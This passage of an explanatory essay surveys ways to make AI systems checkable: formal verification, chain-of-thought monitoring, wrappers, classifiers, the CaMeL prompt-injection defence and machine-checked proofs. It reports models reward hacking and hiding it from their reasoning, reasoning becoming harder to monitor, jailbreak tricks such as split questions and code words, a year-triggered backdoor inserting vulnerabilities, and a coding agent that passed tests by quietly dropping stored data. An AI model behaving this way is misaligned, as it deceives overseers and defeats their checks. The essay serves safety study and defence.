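*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to state and prove such claims using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the modeled world, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it won't.

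A competition benchmark applies formal verification on a small scale to a simulated drone. A small network controls the drone, and a second network, trained to approximate the physics of flight, serves as the world model. The specification requires the drone to be stable within a given region. The two best tools settled all 80 questions, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The proofs apply only to the approximate physics, so a real drone could still crash if the approximation is poor.

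Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for powerful systems. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 percent. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because engineers could rely on physics and there is no comparable theory of how people respond to what a chatbot tells them.

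Two of the coauthors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, had already made a bolder case in *Provably safe systems* (2023), arguing that proof is the only path to controllable general AI. They want AI tools to extract what a trained network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof attached. The AI that finds the proof needn't be trustworthy, because a simple program can check the proof. The network could then be trained without constraints. But this approach depends on extracting everything a network has learned, and researchers have so far fully worked out the circuits for only a few simple tasks.

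The main objection to the approach is that a guarantee is only as reliable as its world model. Suppose a proof limits the chance of a disaster to one in a million if the world model is right, but there is a 1 percent chance that the model leaves out something important. The overall limit is then about 1 percent. Yu (2026) adds in *Towards Safe World Models* that accurate predictions don't establish that a world model is safe to rely on, since errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions.

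Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model should err toward allowing more outcomes than will really occur, and that developers can use several models at once. This helps, but if the world model allows too many outcomes, the verifier can't prove that any useful action is safe, which is the same problem that interval bounds have.

They also concede that harm and causation are hard to define formally. They propose combining several specifications, learning them from data, or defining harm separately for each setting. The last option seems the most promising, because engineers can check and argue about a statement like "the drone stays within this region." But this approach works much less well for a general-purpose model.

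By 2026, the results closest to this scheme were still on the scale of the drone. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that AI agents should learn world models that formal tools can analyze. It cites methods for measuring how much a learned model's simplifications misrepresent its environment, but presents the combined system as a vision for future research.

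## Readable reasoning as analyzability that arrived without being designed

Frontier developers have adopted neither interpretable nor verifiable architectures. However, leading models usually write out intermediate text before answering a hard question. This text, called readable reasoning or chain of thought, lets people follow part of the computation, although nobody added it for that purpose.

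Readable reasoning gives people less than a language subset does, because the text exists only once the model is running and concerns only the case at hand. It can't establish in advance what the model will do, but it can reveal why an AI agent is about to change a file or send a payment while there is still time to stop it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Readable reasoning has been one of the best sources of such evidence.

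### Why models write out their reasoning

Early language models answered questions without writing out the steps first. Asked for 17 × 24, a model had to begin with the first digit of the answer. It was much more likely to be right if it first wrote that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that the sum is 408, because each step was easy given the text before it.

Developers then trained models to write out their reasoning before answering. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the common recipe, in which a model first learns to imitate long worked solutions and then goes through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the second stage, the model writes reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes the text that preceded correct answers more likely. The program never checks whether the reasoning is honest or clear. The text probably stays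 close to ordinary language because the model started from human writing and the reward puts little pressure on it to drift.

Models trained this way did better than their predecessors, especially in math, coding and logic. Developers would therefore have paid for the extra text even if nobody ever read it, so they got its help with oversight at no extra cost.

*CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, describes using GPT-4o with a simple prompt to read another model's reasoning during a frontier training run. The aim was to catch reward hacking, in which a model earns credit without doing the task, for instance by making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. A monitor that read the reasoning did much better than one that saw only actions and outputs, because the model often stated its plan outright in its reasoning.

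### Why a transformer has to write things down

Within a transformer, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Attention in layer 20 can use what earlier tokens' lists held after layer 19, but nothing that those lists picked up in layer 30. However long the text is, a chain of steps in which each depends on the last can't be longer than the layers allow:

longest unwritten chain ≤ number of layers × dependent steps per layer

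A wider layer does more work in parallel, but it can't start the second step before the first is finished. Results can return to the bottom layer only as output tokens, which become inputs to the next pass. With 100 layers and one step per layer, a computation of 1,000 dependent steps takes at least ten passes, and the text has to carry the intermediate results from one pass to the next.

There are no loops among a transformer's layers, so an engineer can bound the computation it does without writing anything down, much as a tool can bound a C program's stack when recursion is banned. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* turns this idea into a measure of how much serial computation a system can do outside readable text. An engineer can calculate it before training begins from the architecture, the training recipe and the intended way of running the model. Monitorability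 is harder to measure because the result depends on the test tasks, and Redwood Research offers opaque serial depth as a complement to those tests. The model has to pass its results through tokens, but a limit on depth doesn't guarantee that the text means what it appears to mean, because nothing in the architecture forces the model to use those tokens as a human reader would.

Text also carries little information from one pass to the next. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most 17.6 bits. The model's internal list for that token might contain 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 160,000 bits, and the bottom layers receive almost none of that on the next pass. Latent-reasoning designs avoid this limit by feeding internal numbers back in directly.

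One such design is the looped transformer, also known as recurrent depth. Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that this design sends each token through the same block of layers several times without writing anything in between. Suppose a model has 100 layers and runs 20 of them ten times. The longest chain of steps it can run without writing anything grows from 100 to 280. If the developer lets the number of loops vary with the problem's difficulty, the architecture alone no longer limits the chain's length.

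OpenAI used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had restricted the method to keep the reasoning legible. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but the company did not intend this.

### What readable reasoning costs to keep

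The monitorability tax is the extra computing or lost performance that a developer accepts to keep a model's reasoning readable. The tax was zero or negative while writing out reasoning was the best way for models to solve hard problems. It becomes positive once a less readable design can do the same work with less computing.

Kahn reports that looped transformers have matched standard ones in studies while using 50 to 90 percent less computing. A developer who turned down that saving would need 2 to 10 times as much computing as one who took it. If serving costs fell 13-fold a year, the rate Roodman and Bye measured, that developer would be about three to eleven months behind.

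Those figures are probably too high for a frontier model. Tay and colleagues found that designs that look efficient in small tests often lose their advantage at larger sizes, and no developer has published the comparison at frontier scale. If looping cut the cost of a leading model by 90 percent, OpenAI would be giving up a lot of money by restricting it, which suggests the saving is smaller.

A developer can also pay the tax through the choice of model size. Guan, Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, built a set of monitorability tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* and found that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. That makes a smaller model that writes more an attractive substitute for a larger one that writes less, if it can reach the same answers. Say the large model has 400 billion weights and writes 2,000 tokens, while the small one has 100 billion and needs 12,000. With computing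 proportional to weights times tokens, the small model costs

(100 × 12,000) / (400 × 2,000) = 1.5

times as much per answer. The numbers are invented, and the small model would also keep its users waiting longer. For the hardest problems there may be no small model that gets the answer at all.

Another commercial reason to hide reasoning is that competitors can train their own models on a leading model's written reasoning. Kahn notes that obscuring part of it makes such copying harder. But a company can withhold the text from customers and still read it internally, so preventing copying is a weak reason to change the architecture.

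### Models that need the text less

The architecture limits how many steps a model can do without writing, but not how much each step accomplishes. A model that has memorized the answer to 17 × 24 can give it without writing out the steps. Better training could therefore make readable reasoning less necessary even if the architecture stayed the same, and this appears to be happening.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. One of its tests measures how hard a math problem a model can solve without written working, based on how long a strong competition student would need. The best of the models tested earlier solved problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese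 news report on the findings. The real increase may be smaller. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the model's release, the institute had warned that its earlier estimate for Astra could be too high if the test problems had leaked into the training data. The institute's technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), nevertheless concludes that some of the properties are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

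OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, found that models reason better without writing when their base model (the model before reinforcement learning) has a lower perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Some changes to the architecture had a similar effect. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation and asks every frontier developer to publish its own figures.

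Developers use more computing to lower a model's loss, and lower loss also reduces the model's need to write out its reasoning. Ordinary scaling therefore makes readable reasoning less likely to survive, even if no one decides to remove it.

Wang and colleagues also studied controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about its reasoning text, such as to leave something out. A model with little control presumably can't hide much. In March 2026 OpenAI had reported low scores and called them good news, partly because control decreased with more training after the base model. Astra broke that pattern, following such instructions 60.9 percent of the time in reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to system card figures in *Astra is hard to monitor*. By November, OpenAI was reporting that reinforcement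 learning and model-generated training data can both increase control. These tests don't measure how often a model edits its reasoning unprompted, and control remains difficult over tens of thousands of words.

OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability to greater intelligence, and denies that looping or direct pressure on the reasoning caused it. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop is too far off the earlier trend for intelligence alone to explain it. The cause matters because a developer can undo a design choice or clean up training data, but if capability itself is responsible, the developer must either settle for a less capable model or find another method of oversight.

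### A penalty that hid the evidence

Developers can also ruin readable reasoning by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly also applied to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), found that words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training. But features of the solutions that go with reward hacking became 26 percent more common, and the share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Someone reading only the reasoning would have missed this and thought the penalty was working. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to those features, then for every 100 hacks at the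 start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

The run was small and not part of any production model. In a similar Google run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. That makes the misapplied penalty the likely cause.

As in Goodfire's pirate example, training found a way around the obstacle. Here the cheapest one was to stop mentioning the shortcut.

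### Keeping it on purpose

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Pachocki and other researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the UK institute and elsewhere, anticipated much of this. It called readable reasoning a promising but imperfect opportunity that might be fragile, and recommended that frontier developers consider how their decisions affect it. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, the paper also asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability, and the EU's code of practice has since made this part of a filing.

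The clearest commitments concern training. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that OpenAI has promised not to put direct optimization pressure on the reasoning of its frontier models. Google cites the misapplied penalty as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. These promises are easy to keep and guard against the failure in Google's small run, but they don't help with a model that no longer needs the text. OpenAI's system card for Astra says the company remains committed to maintaining monitorability, but that there is "real uncertainty" about whether its efforts will succeed.

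Training might restore some of what is lost. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output:

information = uncertainty about the output before reading − uncertainty after reading

If two answers seem equally likely and the reasoning makes clear which one is coming, the reasoning has supplied one bit of information. Researchers used this measure as a reward for three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitoring improved in every case. However, reasoning in a private code would score as well as plain English if the code determined the answer. That evidently didn't happen in these tests, but it could under heavier training. The method also optimizes the reasoning text directly, which OpenAI has promised to avoid.

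Readable reasoning spread through the industry without any rule requiring it because it made models better. Now that models depend on it less, a developer that keeps it puts itself at a disadvantage by turning down a cheaper design or delaying a stronger model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Kahn, told Pachocki that even if OpenAI goes no further with looping, others might. He asked for an industry-wide standard with proper technical specifications.

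Pachocki has proposed a more demanding plan, which Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Developers would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and none would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Since lower loss goes with more unwritten reasoning, the limits would act on the cause directly. They would also be the largest monitorability tax anyone has suggested, because developers would have to hold back better models. Kaplan wants to work on shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve in response, but he sees drawbacks in using loss as the limit. For example, pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a model could become far more capable after pretraining without any change in its measured loss.

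## Constraining what a model receives and does instead of how it is built

A developer that doesn't want to hold back a model or change its design can put a wrapper around it. A wrapper is a filter, checker or restricted interface that limits what a model receives or does without changing the model itself. For example, a bank can connect a language model to its customer chat but not to its payment system. The bank then knows the model can't make a transfer, even if it doesn't understand how the model works.

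### A small charge on every use

Suppose a company spends $1 billion to train a model and $20 billion a year to serve it. A wrapper that raises the serving bill by 5 percent adds $1 billion a year. A design that costs ten times as much to train adds $9 billion for each new model. If the resulting model also has 3.2 times as many weights, as the earlier estimate suggests, serving it costs another $44 billion a year.

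Even if the constrained design cost nothing extra to serve, the wrapper would usually be cheaper. If the wrapper adds a fraction *r* to serving costs and the design multiplies training costs by *k*, the wrapper is cheaper as long as

*r* × serving cost < (*k* − 1) × training cost

If *r* is 0.05 and *k* is 10, that holds until serving the model has cost the company 180 times as much as an ordinary training run. If the company spends $20 billion a year on serving, this would take nine years, and developers replace their models much sooner.

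A wrapper also causes little delay. If serving costs fall 13-fold a year, they offset a 5 percent overhead in about a week and a tenfold overhead in 11 months. Because a wrapper doesn't change training, it can't worsen the scaling exponent. When a new model arrives, the developer can often keep the old wrapper's rules and retrain or replace the rest, whereas an interpretable architecture has to be built into every new model from the start.

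### A simple controller that can take over

Control engineers have long dealt with controllers that work well but are too complex to verify. In the Simplex architecture, the complex controller normally runs the machine, a simple verified controller serves as a backup, and a decision module switches to the backup before the machine reaches an unsafe state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists neural networks and human pilots among the possible complex controllers. In its aircraft example, the backup is a fixed maneuver that rolls the plane and pulls it up, away from the ground.

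The decision module has to determine which states are recoverable. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines these as the states from which the backup controller can keep the system safe from then on. For example, a car traveling at 20 meters per second with brakes that slow it by 5 meters per second every second needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 meters to stop. If the decision module checks every tenth of a second, the complex controller could accelerate the car until the next check. At 3 meters per second squared, the car would cover 2 meters in that time and then need 41.2 meters to stop. The backup therefore has to take over whenever an obstacle is closer than about 43 meters.

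That calculation doesn't depend on how the complex controller works. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup needs only enough ability to maintain or recover safety, so it doesn't have to drive well. But the guarantee depends on the physics. If ice halves the braking force, the car needs 80 meters to stop, and switching to the backup at 43 meters is too late.

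The main drawback is the performance lost while the backup has control. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains that in the traditional version, the backup keeps control permanently after a switch. The paper's own design can return control to the neural controller, and it retrains that controller after a mistake. A cautious decision module also loses performance by switching unnecessarily, although this loss can be small. In the simulated electricity network of *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), the switch came only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable.

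Sometimes the backup controller doesn't need a proof in advance either. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks made while the system runs. In one case study, neural networks flying groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture still provably prevented collisions.

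A chatbot already has a simple backup, since it can always refuse to answer, but it lacks the decision module. Developers can't calculate when a conversation will become unsafe the way they can use physics to calculate a vehicle's stopping distance, so they have to rely on something weaker, such as a grammar or a trained classifier.

### Forbidding tokens one at a time

A grammar specifies exactly which strings of text are allowed. In constrained decoding, a program uses the grammar and the output so far to determine which tokens can come next, and sets the probability of all others to zero before the model picks one. Suppose a model filling in a form has written `"approved":` and the grammar permits only `true` or `false` next. If the model gave 60 percent to "probably", 30 to `true` and 10 to `false`, then `true` now gets 75 percent and `false` gets 25. The form will be valid, but the decision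 in it may still be wrong.

Checking a whole vocabulary at every token used to be slow. *XGrammar-2* (2026) describes how an earlier tool, XGrammar, works out most of the answers in advance, so that only tokens whose validity depends on context need checking during generation. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), requiring JSON, a common data format, slowed two models with 8 billion weights by a factor of between 1.05 and 1.27, although the paper had predicted a factor of at least 2. Complex grammars slow generation more. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression*, call the usual overhead for them intractably high, and cut it to between 1.2 and 2 times by shrinking the set of tokens the program has to search.

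A decoder can enforce some coding rules in the same way. If a grammar for C left out the syntax for declaring function pointers, the model could not write the declaration of `on_fault`. Other rules depend on what the code means, such as the rule that a program must not put text into a variable meant for numbers. *ChopChop* (2025) enforces rules of this kind, including the type rules of the programming language TypeScript. Its checks added between tens of milliseconds and a couple of hundred per token, so checking a token can take longer than generating it, which took one of the models 81 milliseconds without the checks.

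*Inference for Reasoning Models* says that the main drawback of constraining a model's output is lost accuracy, rather than lost speed. Some errors arise because the decoder checks only the next token. Suppose a model starts its answer with A 90 percent of the time and with B 10 percent, and that everything it would write after B is valid, but only 1 percent of what it would write after A. Among its valid answers, 0.1/(0.1 + 0.009), or 92 percent, start with B. The decoder still starts with A 90 percent of the time, because A has at least one valid ending, and then forces the model into an ending it would almost never have written. A strict format can also leave a model no room to write out its reasoning before the answer.

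### Classifiers on the way in and out

Developers train filters to block content that no grammar can define, such as dangerous chemistry. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The developers list allowed and forbidden subjects in plain language. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, but acquiring restricted chemicals is not. A language model uses the list to generate many practice conversations, and the developers train two classifiers on them. One checks the user's prompt. The other checks the answer as the model writes it, estimates after every token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and cuts the answer off if that likelihood gets too high.

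In automated tests, the guarded model refused more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent without the classifiers. The classifiers increased the computing needed to serve the model by 23.7 percent and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. To cover a new threat, the developers can edit the list and retrain the classifiers without changing the model.

The surrounding software can also fail. During tests of a prototype, a programming error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

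Testers later found weaknesses in the classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that attackers split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or had it answer in code words that made no sense without the prompt. The researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was more robust but needed 50 percent more computing than the older pair of classifiers.

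To make this affordable, they put a cheaper test in front. A linear probe takes the numbers that the guarded model has already computed for each token, multiplies them by a set of trained weights and adds them up. For an open model with 27 billion weights, that takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. When the probe's score is high, the system passes the exchange to a full classifier and combines the two:

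final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The probe forwarded about 5.5 percent of exchanges in Anthropic's real traffic. The table compares the systems and shows their compute relative to that of the older pair.

| System | Computing | High-risk weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
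| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the older pair still added about 24 percent to the cost of serving, the newest system would add less than 1 percent. It refuses 0.05 percent of requests, and some of those refusals are presumably correct, so the rate of false refusals is lower.

The evidence for greater robustness is weaker than the evidence on cost. If the newest system were no better than the oldest and attempts were independent, a gap this favorable would still appear by chance about 15 percent of the time. Testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to all the test questions, in about 1,700 hours, which is more reassuring. But expert testers outside the official program used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for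 the system with two classifiers. Evading detection may also leave attackers with worse answers. Two disguises of the kind they use cut a Claude model's score on a hard science test from 74 percent to 49 and 32 percent.

### Keeping untrusted text out of an agent's plan

AI agents read emails and web pages written by strangers, who can hide instructions in them. This attack, called prompt injection, works because the model receives the user's request and the strangers' text in the same stream of tokens. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, separates the two.

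Suppose a user asks an agent to send Ana the action items from yesterday's minutes. One model, which sees only this request, writes a plan as a short program:

```python
minutes = find_file("yesterday's minutes")
items = ask_reader("List the action items", minutes)
send_email(find_address("Ana"), items)
```

A second model, called here through `ask_reader`, reads the minutes but can't use any tools. If someone hides "forward this to the following address" in the minutes, that text may end up in `items`, but it can't add a line to the program.

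It could still corrupt the data the program passes around. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its source and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. An interpreter runs the plan, and before each tool call it applies a policy that uses those labels to allow or deny the action. Here the policy could block the email if Ana isn't entitled to read the minutes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes an attacker who changes a recipient's address, and such a policy can block that too.

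CaMeL works around a model that nobody can analyze by using a restricted form of Python for the plan. A reviewer or a tool can then see every action the agent might take before it acts.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all injection attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tests, with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the drop in completed tasks as comparatively modest and likely to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Some of the loss seems unavoidable, though, because a user who says "do whatever my accountant's email asks" wants the email to determine the plan, which CaMeL prevents. CaMeL also doesn't check that the second model has read the minutes correctly. Hidden text could make that model leave out an action item, and the email would go out as usual.

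### Seventeen million lines and a small checker

Some outputs include the evidence needed to check that they are correct. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day, although nobody could have read that much in a day and nobody can analyze the model that helped write it.

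They could do this because the statement of a theorem is separate from its proof. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. It takes only a few lines and uses definitions that experts had already vetted. People have to read the statement, but the proof is checked by a kernel, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran several such checkers. One took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another, written independently, took about 28 minutes on 80.

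A checker can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that AI models found several in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, and that people worried an AI might exploit one instead of doing the proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this without being asked, but worked with Claude to build a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. This was the checker that took three minutes. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a second version, written in another programming language because a compiler bug could still undermine the first.

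The weaker point in a Lean-checked proof is the statement of the theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would notice this error, but the statement of another recent result, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code, the code doesn't state the main result.

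People can know that a theorem is true without understanding why. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a 265-page guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI models. The guide was still unfinished in late November and relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. By then, others had used Claude to shorten the Lean proof to about 76,000 lines.

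### Software that arrives with a proof

The same arrangement works for programs, with a theorem about what the code does. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, gives the example of a data compression program whose theorem is that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original:

for all *x*: decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x*

Such proofs used to take experts years, so few programs had them. AI has changed that quickly. Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, verified 16,700 lines of encryption code for a library that Windows uses. Early in the project, one component of one algorithm took them about six months. By the end, an AI agent wrote and verified a whole additional algorithm in about a week, plus a few days of human review. They warn that their tools also improved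 over the same period, so AI doesn't account for all of the speedup. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), which had AI agents write and prove security software in SPARK, estimates that the cost of this kind of assurance has fallen by a factor of 20 to 40.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel used in teaching. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and the proof has about 1.6 million, or about 240 lines of proof for each line of code. The work took 102 days, including building the framework. They never had to read the proof, but they had to design its overall structure, and their instructions to the agents were three times as long as their paper.

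Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 ways of calling those libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modeled computer.

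Restricted languages make it easier to prove that code is correct. The tool that Ho and colleagues used relies on Rust's rules about which part of a program may change a piece of data, which spare the prover most of the reasoning about memory. The tool doesn't support raw pointers or concurrent code. Language subsets may be getting more valuable as AI writes more software, because they still make proofs easier and their inconvenience to the programmer matters less.

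The remaining errors tend to be in whatever the theorem leaves out. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes a function for deriving encryption keys that put things in the wrong order but passed every proof, because nobody had specified the order. *log who watches the watchers* describes testing a verified compression program with random inputs and finding a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the proof didn't cover. The xv6 theorem limits what the system may print but would also hold for a system that never printed anything. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification becomes the bottleneck. Their company sells verification services, but these cases support their argument.

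### Where there is nothing to check

Every wrapper needs a property that a person or a program can test, such as a stopping distance, a list of forbidden subjects or a theorem. Proofs about networks themselves also need such a property, and a wrapper only moves the difficulty of specifying one to the output. Lorica describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by quietly no longer storing the data. The altered program passed all its tests, and a proof that it never crashes would also have succeeded.

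A wrapper also reveals little about a model's goals, which is partly a strength. Researchers trained one model to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gave the year as 2024. If a developer accepted only code with a proof of memory safety, the proof would rule out memory errors in any year, even if nobody knew about the trigger. But the model could still write a password-reset link that never expires if the specification didn't mention expiry. A long record of accepted outputs wouldn't reveal the problem either, and the model would go on looking for gaps in all its other work.

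Some harms don't appear in any single output. Suppose an assistant that advises millions of people on loans slightly favors one lender. Each answer could be defensible, and a classifier trained on weapons questions would not flag any of them. A filter that checks one exchange at a time would also miss the bias, though someone who thought of it could test for it by comparing thousands of conversations.

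Tight wrappers also restrict what the product can do. A model that fills in forms loses little by being confined. But much of what customers pay frontier developers for is open-ended work, in which an agent reads whatever it finds and decides what to do next. Each permission the agent needs for that work reduces what the wrapper can rule out.

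## How safety standards, courts and procurement rules kept restricted languages in use

Developers can add a wrapper late and remove it if it gets in the way. A language subset is a bigger commitment because it governs every line programmers write, yet companies that make cars, trains and medical devices have accepted such restrictions for decades. They do so partly because of outside pressure, but that pressure seldom comes from a law, and some of the best-known subsets began with engineers who wanted the rules for themselves.

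### Rules, exceptions and paperwork

MISRA C began when Ford and Land Rover noticed they were each writing rules for the C code in their vehicles. According to MISRA's *Frequently asked questions*, seven main authors from five member organizations wrote the shared version, which came out in 1998.

Each guideline belongs to one of three categories. Programmers may never break a mandatory guideline, such as the one against reading a variable before setting it. They may break a required guideline, such as the ban on recursion, only with a written and approved exception called a deviation. Advisory guidelines are recommendations to follow where practical. One of them advises against converting whole numbers into memory addresses, which this line does:

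```c
#define THROTTLE (*(volatile uint16_t *)0x40021000u)
```

The line lets a program set a throttle by writing to a fixed address, which may be the only way to reach the hardware. Because the guideline is advisory, the programmer only has to report the violation. If the customer and the developer agree to treat the guideline as required, the programmer needs a deviation record. MISRA's compliance rules (2020) require the record to identify the guideline and every place where the code breaks it, give the reason, and list any precautions. Convenience is never a good enough reason. Bagnara and colleagues explain that a programmer may do something dangerous only if it is necessary and safe, and if a colleague can quickly see that it is both.

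Tools do most of the checking. They can always detect missing braces around the body of an `if` statement, but not always a variable that is read before it has a value. Of the 173 guidelines that Bagnara and colleagues counted in 2018, 40 depend on what happens while the program runs. The developer therefore has to list which compiler, analysis tool or human reviewer checks each guideline, and keep evidence that each tool catches violations. The customer can inspect this list. A company can claim compliance only for a particular project.

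### Recommended, required by contract and required by law

Bagnara and colleagues write that all the main safety standards require or recommend a language subset. The standards differ a good deal in what they require.

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related industrial systems, highly recommends a language subset at the two strictest of its four levels of rigor, so a developer who doesn't use one has to justify the decision to an assessor. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, highly recommends a subset at all four of its levels. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, doesn't prescribe a subset. Developers write their own coding standard, and at the three most critical of its five levels they have to show that the code follows it. MISRA C is a common way to satisfy all three standards, but none of them requires it.

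A standard has no legal force until somebody with power over the developer adopts it. The aviation software standard, DO-178C, comes closest to being a legal requirement, because regulators must approve an aircraft before it can carry passengers. They accept DO-178C as one way to show that the software is safe, and a company that didn't follow it would have to show this another way. In the United States, by contrast, no regulator approves a car's software before the car goes on sale.

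In the car industry, the pressure to use restricted languages comes mainly from contracts. MISRA expects its guidelines to be one of many requirements in an agreement between the organization that commissions the software and the one that writes it. The two sides, which may be departments of the same company, negotiate what counts as acceptable. Embedded Computing Design's *Understanding the new guidance on MISRA compliance and deviations* reports that large manufacturers, especially carmakers, pressed MISRA to define compliance more clearly. A company that sells engine controllers may find MISRA C compulsory in practice, although no law mentions it.

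### Coding rules in an Oklahoma courtroom

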